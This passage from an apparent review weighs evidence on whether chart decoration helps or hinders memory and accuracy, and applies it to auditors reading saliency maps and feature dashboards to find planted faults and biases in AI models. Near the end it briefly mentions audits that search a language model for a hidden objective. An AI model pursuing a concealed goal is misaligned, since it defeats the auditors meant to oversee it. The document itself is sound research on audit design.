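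Text mattered a great deal. When a chart had a title, people repeated or reworded it in 46% of their descriptions. Descriptions scored 1.90 on average for charts with titles and 1.30 for charts without. More people remembered the message when the title gave the main finding, such as "66% of Americans feel Romney Performed Better Than Obama in Debates", than when it was vague, such as "Cities". The machine-written label is the closest thing to a title on a feature dashboard. A clear label may therefore help an auditor's memory more than any picture, but if the label is wrong, the auditor will probably remember the mistake.

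The eye tracking suggests that people recognise some charts by their pictures and others by their text. They recognised the most memorable charts with a single look near the centre, but looked back at the title and text of the least memorable ones for something familiar. Recognisable objects appeared in 74% of the most memorable third of charts and in 8% of the least memorable third.

Charts with pictures also got better descriptions, but most of the difference shrinks when one compares charts from the same kind of source:

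| Source | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All charts | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| Infographics | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| News | 2.10 | 1.84 |
| Science | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| Government | 1.46 | 1.36 |

The gap for all charts is 0.51, larger than the gap within any one source, because infographics and news charts use more pictures and also get better descriptions for other reasons, such as their titles. Within infographics, pictures made almost no difference. Borkin and colleagues conclude only that pictures don't hinder memory or understanding, and don't claim that pictures caused the better descriptions. They add that a picture with no clear link to the data can cause confusion.

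Charts that repeated their data, for instance with numbers printed on the bars, got better descriptions than charts that didn't (2.01 against 1.70). Tufte would have erased many of those numbers as redundant. This too is a correlation, and it nearly disappears when charts are compared only with others from the same source.

There are two reasons to be careful with the ratings. First, a cartoon is easier to recognize when blurred, so it probably gives a better hint than a blurred bar chart, a bias that Borkin and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the kinds of chart that people described best also had more descriptions with factual errors, about 15% for infographics and 16% for news charts, compared with 9% for government charts. The better descriptions were longer, which left more room for errors, but an auditor who confidently misremembers a display could be worse off than one who goes back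 to check.

Fixed questions with right answers would avoid much of this. *VisRecall++*, a collection of eye-tracking data from 40 people and 200 charts, uses such questions. People look at a chart for ten seconds and then answer questions about, for example, its title or extreme values.

### Whether people remember the numbers

In *ISOTYPE Visualization*, Haroz, Kosara and Franconeri (2015) tested memory for exact values, varying the decoration while controlling the rest of the chart. ISOTYPE is a style from the 1920s that shows quantities as rows or stacks of small icons. In the first experiment, 22 students saw a chart with three values between 1 and 5 for 1.5 seconds, then typed the values from memory. The charts showed values as bars, stacks of plain shapes, single stretched icons or stacks of icons. Another version put an ordinary bar chart in front of a large picture that was related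 to the topic but showed no data.

Using icons instead of plain shapes made no difference, which surprised the researchers. Stacks helped, whether made of icons or plain shapes. People can take in up to four or five objects at a glance, and a stack shows the value both as a height and as a number of objects. The background picture did the most harm, with errors 45% larger than the average for the other four kinds of chart. Replacing the words under the bars with icons also increased errors.

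In the terms used for interpretability displays, the stacked icons are a choice of encoding and the background picture is ornament, and only the ornament made memory worse. In *isotype visualization*, a blog post about the study, Kosara, who works on data visualisation at Tableau, warned against using the study to justify chart junk. The benefit of stacking is unlikely to carry over to attribution scores, because nobody can show +0.14 as a stack of four icons or fewer without changing the units.

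In *An Empirical Study on Using Visual Metaphors in Visualization*, Borgo, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues found a benefit where Haroz and colleagues found none. Their participants answered questions about 72 charts, half of them with pictures that suggested the topic, while doing a second task on the same screen. The second task was meant to imitate reading email while half-watching a presentation. People remembered the information in the decorated charts better. The pictures slowed them down when they searched a chart, and had mixed effects on whether they grasped its main idea.

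Peña, Ragan and Harrison (2020), in *Memorability of Enhanced Informational Graphics*, point out that people in that experiment took longer to interpret the decorated charts, so they may have remembered more simply because they looked for longer. Their own experiment tested memory after a week. Eighty people saw 18 bar, line and pie charts, some with decoration related to the topic, some with unrelated decoration and some plain. To make sure that people took in the data, the researchers asked them two questions about each chart and let them move on only when they had got both right.

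A week later, people tried to pick the real titles from a list that included false ones, answered the original questions again without the charts, and adjusted a bar, line or slice to the size they remembered. Decoration had no detectable effect on memory for the values in either the questions or the adjusting task. People remembered titles better with related decoration than with unrelated decoration, but the advantage of related decoration over plain charts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058).

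In a final test, people saw each chart without its text and chose its theme from six options. They chose correctly most often for charts with related decoration, less often for plain charts, and least often for charts with unrelated decoration. Peña and colleagues concluded that unrelated decoration interferes with memory.

However, the answer options differed between the three kinds of chart, and guessing alone could produce the same order. For charts with related decoration, three of the six options fitted the picture, including the right one, so someone who remembered nothing and picked an option that fitted the picture would be right a third of the time. For plain charts, a blind guess would be right a sixth of the time. For charts with unrelated decoration, the options that fitted the picture were all wrong, so picking one would always fail. With six charts of each kind, the expected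 scores are two, one and zero. The evidence that irrelevant pictures do harm therefore comes mainly from Haroz and colleagues, who measured it seconds after viewing and without this problem.

The lack of any effect on values is hard to reconcile with the strong result that Bateman and colleagues found for categories and values. The difference may be because Holmes built the data into the picture. The monster's teeth are the bars, so anyone who remembers the mouth also remembers that the bars got longer. Peña and colleagues placed pictures in and around a standard chart, where people could remember the picture without the data. Most decoration that a designer might add to an interpretability tool would also be separate from the data. The tool's numbers change with every input, so a designer could not draw a picture to fit them in advance.

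### Whether people read decorated charts as well

The claim that decoration doesn't impair reading relies heavily on weak evidence from Bateman and colleagues. People spent 2.60 minutes on the decorated charts and 2.43 on the plain ones. The difference was not significant, but with only 20 people, the data are consistent with anything from no slowdown to one of roughly 15%. People spent 13% of their viewing time on parts of Holmes's charts that showed no data, which did little harm when they could look for as long as they wanted.

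Burns, Xiong and colleagues (2022) observed in *Designing with Pictographs* that researchers still knew little about how pictographs affect understanding, as opposed to memory. They ran two online experiments on charts that show parts of a whole. Their subtitle describes a way to envision topics "without sacrificing understanding".

The best recent evidence that decoration can help reading comes from research on teaching. Huang, Lee and Nobre (2025), in *From Reality to Recognition*, redrew eight types of chart as familiar scenes. A histogram became stacks of exam papers, and a waterfall chart, which shows a total going up and down in steps, became a level from a Mario video game. Each of 128 people used one unfamiliar chart type in both forms. They scored 22.91 out of 40 on analysis tasks with the redrawn charts and 19.77 with the standard ones.

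The redrawn charts also seemed to help people learn to read the standard ones. People who saw the redrawn version first scored 21.42 on the standard chart, compared with 18.11 for people who started with the standard chart. Practice does not seem to have been the main reason, because people who saw the redrawn chart second did no better on it than people who saw it first.

But some people mistook the scenery for data. One thought the waterfall chart was about getting a better score in Mario. Others concluded that the histogram ranked students from best to worst, because the designers happened to arrange the stacks in descending order. People also struggled with questions that went beyond what the scene showed, such as what would happen if a value changed. Huang and colleagues left the effect on long-term memory to future work.

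A scene like this might help train new auditors, who have to learn what a feature dashboard shows before they can use one. It is riskier in the tool itself, because an auditor could mistake the order of the stacks for something the model did.

### Why decoration might help memory

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the memory results, and they lead to different advice for designers. One is that a picture gives the brain a second record of the information, alongside the words. Haroz and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which divers who memorised words under water recalled them better there than on land, because the surroundings brought the words back. A picture could prompt recall in a similar way. But if this worked for exact values, the icons in Haroz and colleagues' own experiment should have reduced errors, and they did not.

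Distinctiveness has better support. Holmes's charts all look different, while plain bar charts look much alike. In the one-second experiment, people often failed to recognise repeated bar charts and tables and also "recognised" ones they had never seen, as they would if they were mixing them up. People remembered unusual types of chart well even without pictures. Distinctiveness could also explain why people remembered Holmes's charts better than plain ones after three weeks but not after five minutes, if it took time for them to start confusing the plain charts.

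The last explanation is that decoration helps people remember charts by stirring emotion. Bateman and colleagues cite research in which people remembered the positions of both pleasant and unpleasant pictures better than those of neutral ones, so the strength of the feeling seems to matter more than its kind. Their participants enjoyed Holmes's charts more, but the experiment could not separate the effect of that enjoyment from the effect of the pictures that caused it. None of the other experiments separated the explanations either.

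If decoration helps people remember mainly by making each display distinctive, putting the same mascot on every feature dashboard would not help. A different picture for each feature might help an auditor find a page again, but there is little reason to expect it to help them remember the activation values on that page.

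## The argument that decoration slows and misleads readers

An auditor usually has the display on screen while deciding whether a model is faulty, so reading it accurately matters at least as much as remembering it later. Minimalists argue that people have limited attention and that ink showing no data draws some of it away from the data. Removing that ink should therefore make a chart faster to read and reduce mistakes. McGurgan and colleagues describe this as a common belief about high data-ink ratios, and add that some researchers think it rests on Tufte's intuitions rather than on experiments.

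The argument could fail even if attention is limited. A gridline may take a little attention but save more by making a bar's height easier to judge, and a border may take so little that removing it makes no measurable difference.

### What competes for attention

The limit on attention is well established. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) reviews experiments in which people do two things at once, which usually makes them slower, less accurate or both. In one experiment, people who searched a display while memorising words missed more targets and recalled fewer words than when they did each task alone. These experiments don't show that decoration uses up attention, because a border on a chart isn't a second task that readers have to respond to.

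Gillan, Wickens and colleagues (1998), in *Guidelines for Presenting Quantitative Data in HFES Publications*, explain that people search the marks in a graph one by one, so unnecessary marks tend to slow them down. *FocusAdapt* (2026) reports a similar effect with physical objects, though a cluttered room is very different from a bar chart. People wearing a headset arranged rooms and assembled blocks faster, and found the work less demanding, when they could see less clutter. They also wanted to keep some irrelevant objects, for instance because these gave context.

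In charts, a background seems to do the most harm when it looks like the data. Gillan and Sorenson (2009), in *Effects of Graph Backgrounds on Visual Search*, had 18 people read graphs against a blank background, a background of circles or a background of rectangles. People read bar graphs most accurately against the circles and least accurately against the rectangles, with the blank background in between. Gillan's explanation is that a viewer first takes in the whole picture at once, and anything that contrasts with its surroundings "pops out", as rectangular bars do against circles but not against other rectangles.

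If the minimalist argument were right, the blank background should have done best, but it came second. This is weak evidence for adding circles, since the study was small and its abstract reports their advantage only for questions about the difference between two values. The harm from similar shapes is easier to believe. A feature dashboard that shades active words in orange and also uses orange for its menus and buttons would probably cause the same problem.

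### Reading values from bars and lines

Gillan and Richman (1994) tested the data-ink ratio more directly in *Minimalism and the Syntax of Graphs*. Background pictures hurt performance, but some axis lines helped, and the effects depended on the type of graph and the question asked. In *Graphs via Ink*, Kulla-Mader (2007) summarises the exception to the rule against extra ink as ink that illustrates meaning.

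An older model of graph reading helps explain why an axis can be worth including. In *Process and Representation in Graphical Displays*, Gillan, Lewis and Rudisill timed people as they answered eight types of question using scatter plots, line graphs and stacked bars. Their first model, which assumed that people always look up values and do arithmetic with them, explained 61% of the variation in response times. A revised model, in which people answer some questions just by comparing positions, explained 91%. Most steps took about a second.

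On the lender's chart, an auditor can tell whether postcode raised the estimate more than existing debt did by comparing the lengths of the two bars, without using the axis. Working out how much missed payments and postcode added together takes seven steps. The auditor finds the name, the bar and the value on the axis for each, then adds 0.21 and 0.14. Erasing the axis would save ink but make this sum much harder to work out, unless the chart printed the values beside the bars. Gillan, Wickens and colleagues recommend printing them when readers need exact amounts as well as the pattern.

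According to the same guidelines, tick marks between widely spaced numbers help readers estimate a value, but a tick beside every printed number adds nothing and can lengthen reading time. An extra second per display, however, would add only a little over three minutes to a session of two hundred displays, which matters much less than a missed fault.

Several experiments found no effect on accuracy. James Kelly gave one group of volunteers illustrated newspaper graphs and another group stripped-down versions. The blog post *Does chart junk really damage the readability of your graph?* (2018) quotes a passage from his report in which the groups "made a nearly identical number of errors" and no single graph produced a significant difference. Bateman and colleagues also found no difference in accuracy when people described charts in front of them. But one reader of the blog post objected that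 Kelly had used only horizontal bar charts with illustrations on or behind them. McGurgan and colleagues also cite his work as evidence about recall, so it may be weaker evidence about reading than the blog post suggests. And an error count can't show whether the illustrations slowed people down.

McGurgan (2015), in *Data-ink Ratio and Task Complexity in Graph Comprehension*, also found that accuracy and mental effort were similar across data-ink ratios for bar graphs and boxplots. Some participants drew back ink that the experimenter had removed from the plainer graphs, presumably because they found it useful.

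Kulla-Mader's own experiment shows how easily a test can miss a difference. Twelve students answered three simple questions, such as true-or-false ones, about each of three bar graphs, and got 107 of the 108 answers right. The only mistake was on the plainest graph. With scores this high, removing ink could hardly improve accuracy, and extra ink would have to be very harmful to reduce it.

Decoration that changes the shape of the data marks may be a bigger problem than a picture near them. *Shaping Plant-Like Shape-Changing Interfaces as Vertical Charts*, a 2026 paper on physical charts, summarises earlier experiments in which altered bar shapes strongly affected error rates while pictorial bars had no discernible effect. A bar with a rounded or pointed top leaves a reader unsure which part shows the value.

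### Watching for values that go out of range

The chart experiment closest to surveillance work is Blasio and Bisantz's *A comparison of the effects of data-ink ratio on performance* (2002). Participants watched process control variables, like those a factory operator might monitor, on a display with a low, medium or high data-ink ratio, and responded when one went out of range. Blasio and Bisantz measured how fast people responded, how heavy the work felt, and their situation awareness, roughly how well they knew what the process was doing.

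People reacted fastest with the highest ratio, and their reaction times with the low and medium ratios were similar. The ratio had no effect on situation awareness. McGurgan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for medium ratios, but neither result shows an advantage for the medium ratio.

The fastest display may have differed from the others in more than its data-ink ratio, so the result is weaker support for Tufte than it first appears. Blasio and Bisantz suggest that the low and medium displays produced similar times because they shared a "graphical specifier", the visual property that stands for a value, such as the length of a bar. This implies that the fastest display used a different one. For instance, a table of numbers has a very high data-ink ratio, but erasing a bar chart's gridlines doesn't turn it into a table. If people respond faster with a table than with a bar chart,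 it may be because they find it easier to check a printed number against a limit.

The comparison between the low and medium displays is therefore the fairer test of extra ink, which made little difference to speed there. Reaction times are also weak evidence about auditors because someone who becomes more willing to raise an alarm will often raise it sooner. A faster response could reflect a change in response criterion with no gain in sensitivity.

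### Finding risky stretches of artery

In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (2011), Borkin, Gajos and colleagues gave twenty-one Harvard medical students a task much more like an audit. The students had to find every stretch of artery where the blood exerts unusually little friction on the wall, because dangerous plaques tend to form there. The displays coloured patients' arteries by simulated friction, and specialists in cardiovascular imaging prepared the answer keys.

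After two practice images, each student searched six more, alternating between a flat tree diagram of the arteries and a 3D model that they could rotate. Some students saw rainbow colours, and the others saw a scale that runs between red and black, with white in the middle. Students found 77% of the risky regions in the flat diagrams and 56% in the 3D models. Those using the red-and-black scale found about 47% more regions than those using rainbow colours in the flat diagrams, and about 82% more in the 3D models.

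Harvard's *A better view of heart disease* (2011) gives the two extremes as 39% and 91%. The other two figures in this table follow approximately from the improvements that the paper reports:

| Share of risky regions found | Rainbow | Red and black |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% |
| Flat diagram | about 62% | 91% |

The participants were students working on a laptop in a study session, although the Harvard article says the improvement came "in a clinical setting". The effect is still very large.

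With the flat diagram, students using the rainbow also finished faster, averaging 47 seconds per image compared with 65 for the other group. But they found fewer regions, and the difference in time per region was not significant. A designer who measured only how long people took would have chosen the wrong colours. The rainbow group also felt no less confident. When Borkin and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten doctors and researchers, nine of the ten liked the rainbow best, partly because they were used to it.

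The study had only six false alarms, all with 3D models, so students didn't do better with the better displays by flagging everything. But, as Skinner and Giesbrecht warn, when false alarms are this rare, it's unclear whether the rainbow made students less sensitive or more cautious.

The study didn't test decoration. The colour scale encoded data, and the flat and 3D displays differed in much more than styling. The 3D models hid some arteries behind others, and students had to rotate them and had trouble remembering which regions they had already marked. The flat diagram lost some of the anatomy that surgeons need. The study provides a good deal of evidence about colour and layout, and a reason to test the colour scales of saliency maps, but it doesn't support removing frames and gridlines.

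A much broader review, *Choosing specifiers* (Carswell, 1992), had similar findings. It used results from 39 experiments to compare Tufte's principle with a model that predicts performance from the visual property used to show each value, and the model did better. Position, length and angle gave similar results, while area and volume were consistently worse. The model predicted performance best when people had the graph in front of them and were focusing on particular values. It did less well when they had to combine information from the whole graph, which auditors must do as well as read particular values.

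### Interesting but irrelevant details

Research on learning gives a separate reason to expect harm from decoration, even when it doesn't cover or crowd the data. "Seductive details" are interesting but irrelevant additions to teaching material, such as stories about people struck by lightning in a lesson on how lightning forms. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), in *Keep It Coherent*, combined 58 studies and found that such details lowered learning by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.33). If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who saw the details would score at about the 37th percentile of those who hadn't.

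The details may distract learners from the lesson. They may also lead learners to organise what they read around the wrong idea, which would be worse for an auditor. For example, a drawing of a police badge on a feature dashboard could lead someone to read every text example as being about crime, when the feature responds to formal titles.

The experiments mostly tested what people had learned, though, whereas an auditor can keep checking the display. The finding also concerns irrelevant material. It is consistent with the harm that Haroz and colleagues found from background pictures, but it has little bearing on gridlines or reference lines, which aren't seductive details.

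### Recent tests on dashboards and documents

Dashboard studies don't clearly support minimalism either. In *Graphical features of interactive dashboards have little influence on engineering students*, students whose dashboards had the most features did no better on a design task than those whose dashboards had the fewest, but rated their own performance higher. Graphical features didn't improve performance over numbers alone, although a visual display of the system's outcomes did help. The paper recommends minimal features, which is sensible if extra ones take up space and development time. The reported results don't show that the extra features made anyone worse at the task.

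Ettling, Steinmann and colleagues (2025) compared dark and light themes on a dashboard that people used to make decisions. The dark theme improved accuracy and confidence on tasks of medium difficulty. Removing clutter can't explain the improvement, since changing the theme removes nothing. The experiment would be worth repeating before using it to choose a theme for auditors, because an advantage at one level of difficulty may not extend to others.

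*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026) tracked the eyes of six people as they read passages with and without small graphics in the text. The graphics had no significant effect on comprehension scores. In passages with few data, all six people read the version with circular graphics more slowly. If the graphics made no difference, all six reading times would differ in the same direction only about one time in 32. But readers reported being more familiar with the passages that had no graphics, which could explain why they read them faster.

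### When removing ink helps

*Charting Public Health* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of embellishment are "highly context-dependent", but the reading experiments help show when it hurts. Some non-data-ink takes up readers' limited attention, especially backgrounds that resemble the data and extra marks that people have to search through. Readers use other non-data-ink to do the task, though, so removing it can make them slower or less accurate. The minimalist advice to remove non-data-ink therefore works for ink that an auditor doesn't need, although the benefit may be too small to detect when the display is simple.

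A designer won't always know which marks auditors need. Gillan, Wickens and colleagues suggest a compromise called "ghosting", which means drawing the less important marks in a pale but visible grey. On the lender's chart, pale gridlines would let an auditor look up a value without making the bars harder to pick out.

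## How an audit differs from the tasks in the chart studies

Most of the chart experiments tested either what people remembered about a chart or how quickly and accurately they read it. Auditors also remember and read displays, but under different conditions. The last column of the table shows whether each difference weakens the findings on recall, on reading speed and accuracy ("speed"), or both.

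| Question | Chart studies | Audit | Weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the designer know the message? | Usually | No | Recall |
| Is the display in view during the judgement? | Not in memory tests | Usually | Recall |
| How many displays does one person read? | Often fewer than 20, but hundreds in some memory tests | Possibly hundreds | Both |
| How rare is the target? | Common, or there is none | Possibly very rare | Speed |
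| Is there a known right answer? | Yes | Only if someone planted the fault | Both |
| What do mistakes cost? | Almost nothing | A miss may cost far more than a false alarm | Both |
| How expert is the reader? | Mostly students and online workers | Trained, at least in using the tool | Both |

Holmes could match a picture to his message, but the designer of a feature dashboard can't do that in advance. The speed findings depend less on this match, since a background that looks like the bars slows reading whatever the bars show.

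The difference in the second row is the strongest reason to doubt that the recall findings apply to audits, because an auditor can look at the display again. The students in the artery experiment searched only six images each, too few to show whether people get used to a distracting design or grow tired of it.

When faults are rare, a decoration that raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can add far more false alarms than hits. The red border in the earlier example raised an auditor's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.20. If only 10 displays in 1,000 are faulty, instead of half, the border adds one hit (9 instead of 8) and 99 false alarms (198 instead of 99) at the same rates. An experiment with equal numbers of faulty and sound displays would make the border look much more useful than it would be in such an audit.

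Reading experiments also score only how well people read a chart, whereas an auditor has to reach a verdict on the model. An auditor can read the postcode's +0.14 correctly and still not know whether the model discriminates. Misreading a chart has no consequences for a participant, but it may lead an auditor to approve a harmful model, which fits the doubts Bateman and colleagues had about safety-critical systems. Practice might teach auditors to ignore a fussy border, or it might attach them to a poor design, like the doctors who preferred rainbow colours.

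Blasio and Bisantz's monitoring experiment is closer to an audit than most chart studies are, because people had to notice a problem on a display in front of them. But they knew to look for a value outside its range, while auditors often don't know what a problem would look like.

### When an audit relies on memory

A defender of decoration could reply that auditors do need memory, because many faults only show up across several displays. One saliency map with red on the rails under a train proves little, but an auditor who remembers that the last six maps looked the same becomes suspicious. Auditors also hand work over to colleagues and report to decision makers who may see three of two hundred displays and have to remember the auditor's reasons at a meeting a week later.

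This is a good reply, and it means that some of the recall findings still apply to audits. They probably apply best to the final report, because the auditor knows the message by the time they write it, and its reader is busy, much like the readers of *Time*. A drawing of a train on its rails might help a manager remember why the model failed the audit.

The case for decoration is weaker during the search itself. The best-supported explanation for the memory benefit is that decoration makes charts distinctive. But to notice a repeated fault, an auditor has to see that two displays are alike, and giving each one a different picture could make this harder.

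Auditors might also give too much weight to vivid displays. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose 40 of 200 maps show a model relying on grass in the background, and 5 show it relying on a watermark that stands out in bright red. An auditor who remembers four cases of each might report the faults as equally common, although the grass fault is eight times as common. Remembering the watermark would be useful if it were the more dangerous fault, but a designer who chose the colours in advance couldn't have known whether it was. This is an inference from how memory works in general, since none of the chart experiments asked people to estimate how often something had appeared.

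*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that people generalise from too few cases. The researchers gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to examine a model that identifies ten species of bird, in which they had planted several faults. All the training photographs of gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, for instance, and those of pine grosbeaks showed the red males but not the yellow females. Other faults led the model to correct answers for bad reasons, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. Participants could use saliency maps, lists of the features the model relied on, a search tool and a table of which species the model confused.

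On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with ways to correct them, and some experienced participants found seven. But some people formed a theory from very few images, did not check it and proposed the wrong correction. One participant decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species and looked at more images to confirm this, but never worked out which colours and species were the problem or looked for other faults.

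Most participants also focused on the model's mistakes and did not think to look for faults behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them. Some found these faults by accident, because the interface put correctly and incorrectly classified images side by side. Only two participants could suggest a plausible cause for the rarest error, a single goldfinch that the model classified as a woodpecker. The others complained that they had no similar cases to compare it with.

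Participants said that the lists, which showed how often the model used each feature, could have kept them from generalising too quickly. Side-by-side views and counts therefore seem a better memory aid for auditors than decoration, because they leave less to remember. Participants did want a more modern look, and rated the interface 3.31 out of 5 for attractiveness. Balayn and colleagues did not test whether a more attractive version would help participants find more faults, and they had no comparison group without explanations.

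### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance, leaving out studies that only asked whether people liked or trusted the maps. Of the 68, 47 compared the maps with no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading much into the counts, since they don't measure the size of an effect. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

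The results depended heavily on the task. Müller separates tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting what a model will answer, from tasks that focus on the image, such as naming a bird or looking for a tumour. Maps helped more often when the task focused on the AI, as an audit does. They helped with those tasks mainly when the model was wrong, but with image-focused tasks only when it was right.

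Even so, the benefit could be small. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph, after studying 12 similar examples. People whose examples came with saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The maps helped people notice features that the network responded to, but this helped them only a little in predicting its answers.

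Saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a model's biases. Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows which area of an image a model relies on, but not which features in that area it uses. The cactus is in a different place from the woodpecker, so a map can reveal that the model relies on the cactus. A map is much less useful for the pine grosbeak, because the highlight would cover the bird whether the model relied on its shape or only on its red colour.

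Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which Müller describes, support this explanation. In each, people tried to predict a model's answers. Maps helped when the model had a bias, and when it had found a reliable way to tell two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help when the model kept confusing two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

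Müller also found that the explanations themselves mattered surprisingly little. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. But as Müller points out, estimating an age depends on interpreting wrinkles rather than finding them, so even a perfect map would be of little help. The study therefore doesn't show that the styling of a map matters even less. Müller also cites a simulated quality inspection in which people did need to know where to look, and misplaced highlights made them perform worse than they did with no highlights.

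*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw maps of the eye-catching parts of a photograph, calculated without using the model, predicted the model's answers less well than people who saw no maps. Müller notes that in a study of whether people could tell that a model relied on an artefact, they could with Grad-CAM but did no better than chance with another method. These experiments changed the information on the display as well as its appearance, so they don't measure the effect of decoration. But they suggest that a display's details can matter in an audit even if they didn't in most of the 68 studies.

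Two gaps in this research are a particular problem for auditors. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and only about 6% used AI experts. Researchers also rarely distinguished a model's misses from its false alarms, which can affect people very differently. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to see disease in healthy images. If most of the displays in an audit are sound, a similar effect could produce many false alarms.

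### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Two experiments with planted faults come closest to an audit. The first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

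One model was sound. Another was trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles, so it could rely on the background instead of the dog. A third was trained on random labels, and a fourth had lost the trained weights in its last layer. In the remaining condition, the sound model had to classify breeds not in its training data.

People firmly rejected the models with random labels and lost weights, and did not recommend the one given unfamiliar breeds. But they did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and hardly used the maps. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human testers with a program and likewise found that the model's prediction alone was enough to detect label errors.

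The background fault is a better test of the maps, because the predicted breeds were probably right most of the time. These are the average ratings, by the method used to calculate the maps:

| Map | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound model with the first two methods, but they rated the faulty model slightly higher with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image changes from a black picture to the real one. The result depended heavily on the method, which is another reason not to apply Müller's general finding to audits.

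Adebayo and colleagues thought the maps had limited value because people rejected this model less firmly than the others. Most testers said the maps failed to highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They had noticed the evidence but did not treat it as decisive, perhaps because the model's answers looked right. Drawing the maps more clearly might not have changed their minds.

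Every tester in the experiment saw a map, so we cannot tell how people would have judged the same models without one. Müller nevertheless counts the study as evidence that maps help. Another limit is that many people can recognise a beagle, so they could easily spot wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would still rely on the labels in a field they know nothing about.

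### Knowing what to look for

The second experiment addressed the lack of a comparison. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a model themselves. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal.

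Some people saw no explanation, and some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. A further condition used a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
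|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Of those who had been warned, only people shown TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model. Müller reads the results more favourably, since people shown maps were less willing to recommend the faulty model than people without them. Both readings fit the numbers, but an auditor who only answers "maybe" has not prevented anyone from releasing the model.

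The gap between the ratings for the sound and faulty models is a rough guide to sensitivity. Without a warning, it was zero for people with no explanation and one point for people with SmoothGrad or TCAV. The training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. For people with TCAV, the warning also lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged. Their rejection of the faulty model may therefore partly reflect a stricter response criterion, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

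Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps by computer, which helps explain why people struggled. One of their examples is a model that estimates age from X-rays of the hand but has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. No map of those images can highlight the tag, however well a designer draws it. If the auditor had a sound model for comparison, its maps might look different, but the difference would not reveal the tag.

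Maps of images that do contain the tag can instead make a sound model look faulty. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical and a score near 0 means unrelated. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. These maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for a sound model as for a faulty one, so an auditor who knew about the tag could easily raise a false alarm.

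An experiment on decoration that used maps like these might find no difference between plain and decorated versions because neither contained enough evidence. A fair test needs a fault that people can detect from at least one version.

### Planted faults in recent studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 give human reviewers a faulty model to judge. The most relevant, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), showed online participants explanation dashboards with one of three levels of "trust junk" to test whether it could persuade them that a biased model was fair and useful. It also checked their written answers for signs that they had noticed discrimination by race or gender. This study is much closer to the chartjunk question than either experiment by Adebayo and colleagues because it varied the persuasive material itself. To separate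 sensitivity from response criterion, such an experiment would also need a fair model with the same three levels of trust junk.

*DEXTER* (2025) used two versions of a classifier, one trained with a gender bias and one without. One hundred online workers read computer-written reports about the two versions and rated how well each report reflected whether the bias was present. Rating a report is easier than an auditor's task of finding the bias and deciding what to do about it.

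*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) put errors into the explanations instead of the model. Its 200 participants saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and tried to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. The data were artificial time series, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. An auditor who made the same mistake might judge a model correctly but tell its developers to fix the wrong thing.

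Audits in which teams search a language model for a hidden objective are more realistic, but they are hard to turn into experiments on design. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise found the objective, and that people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Researchers comparing a plain tool with a decorated one would need new teams for each version, and many more than four.

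## Experiments that change how a saliency map is drawn

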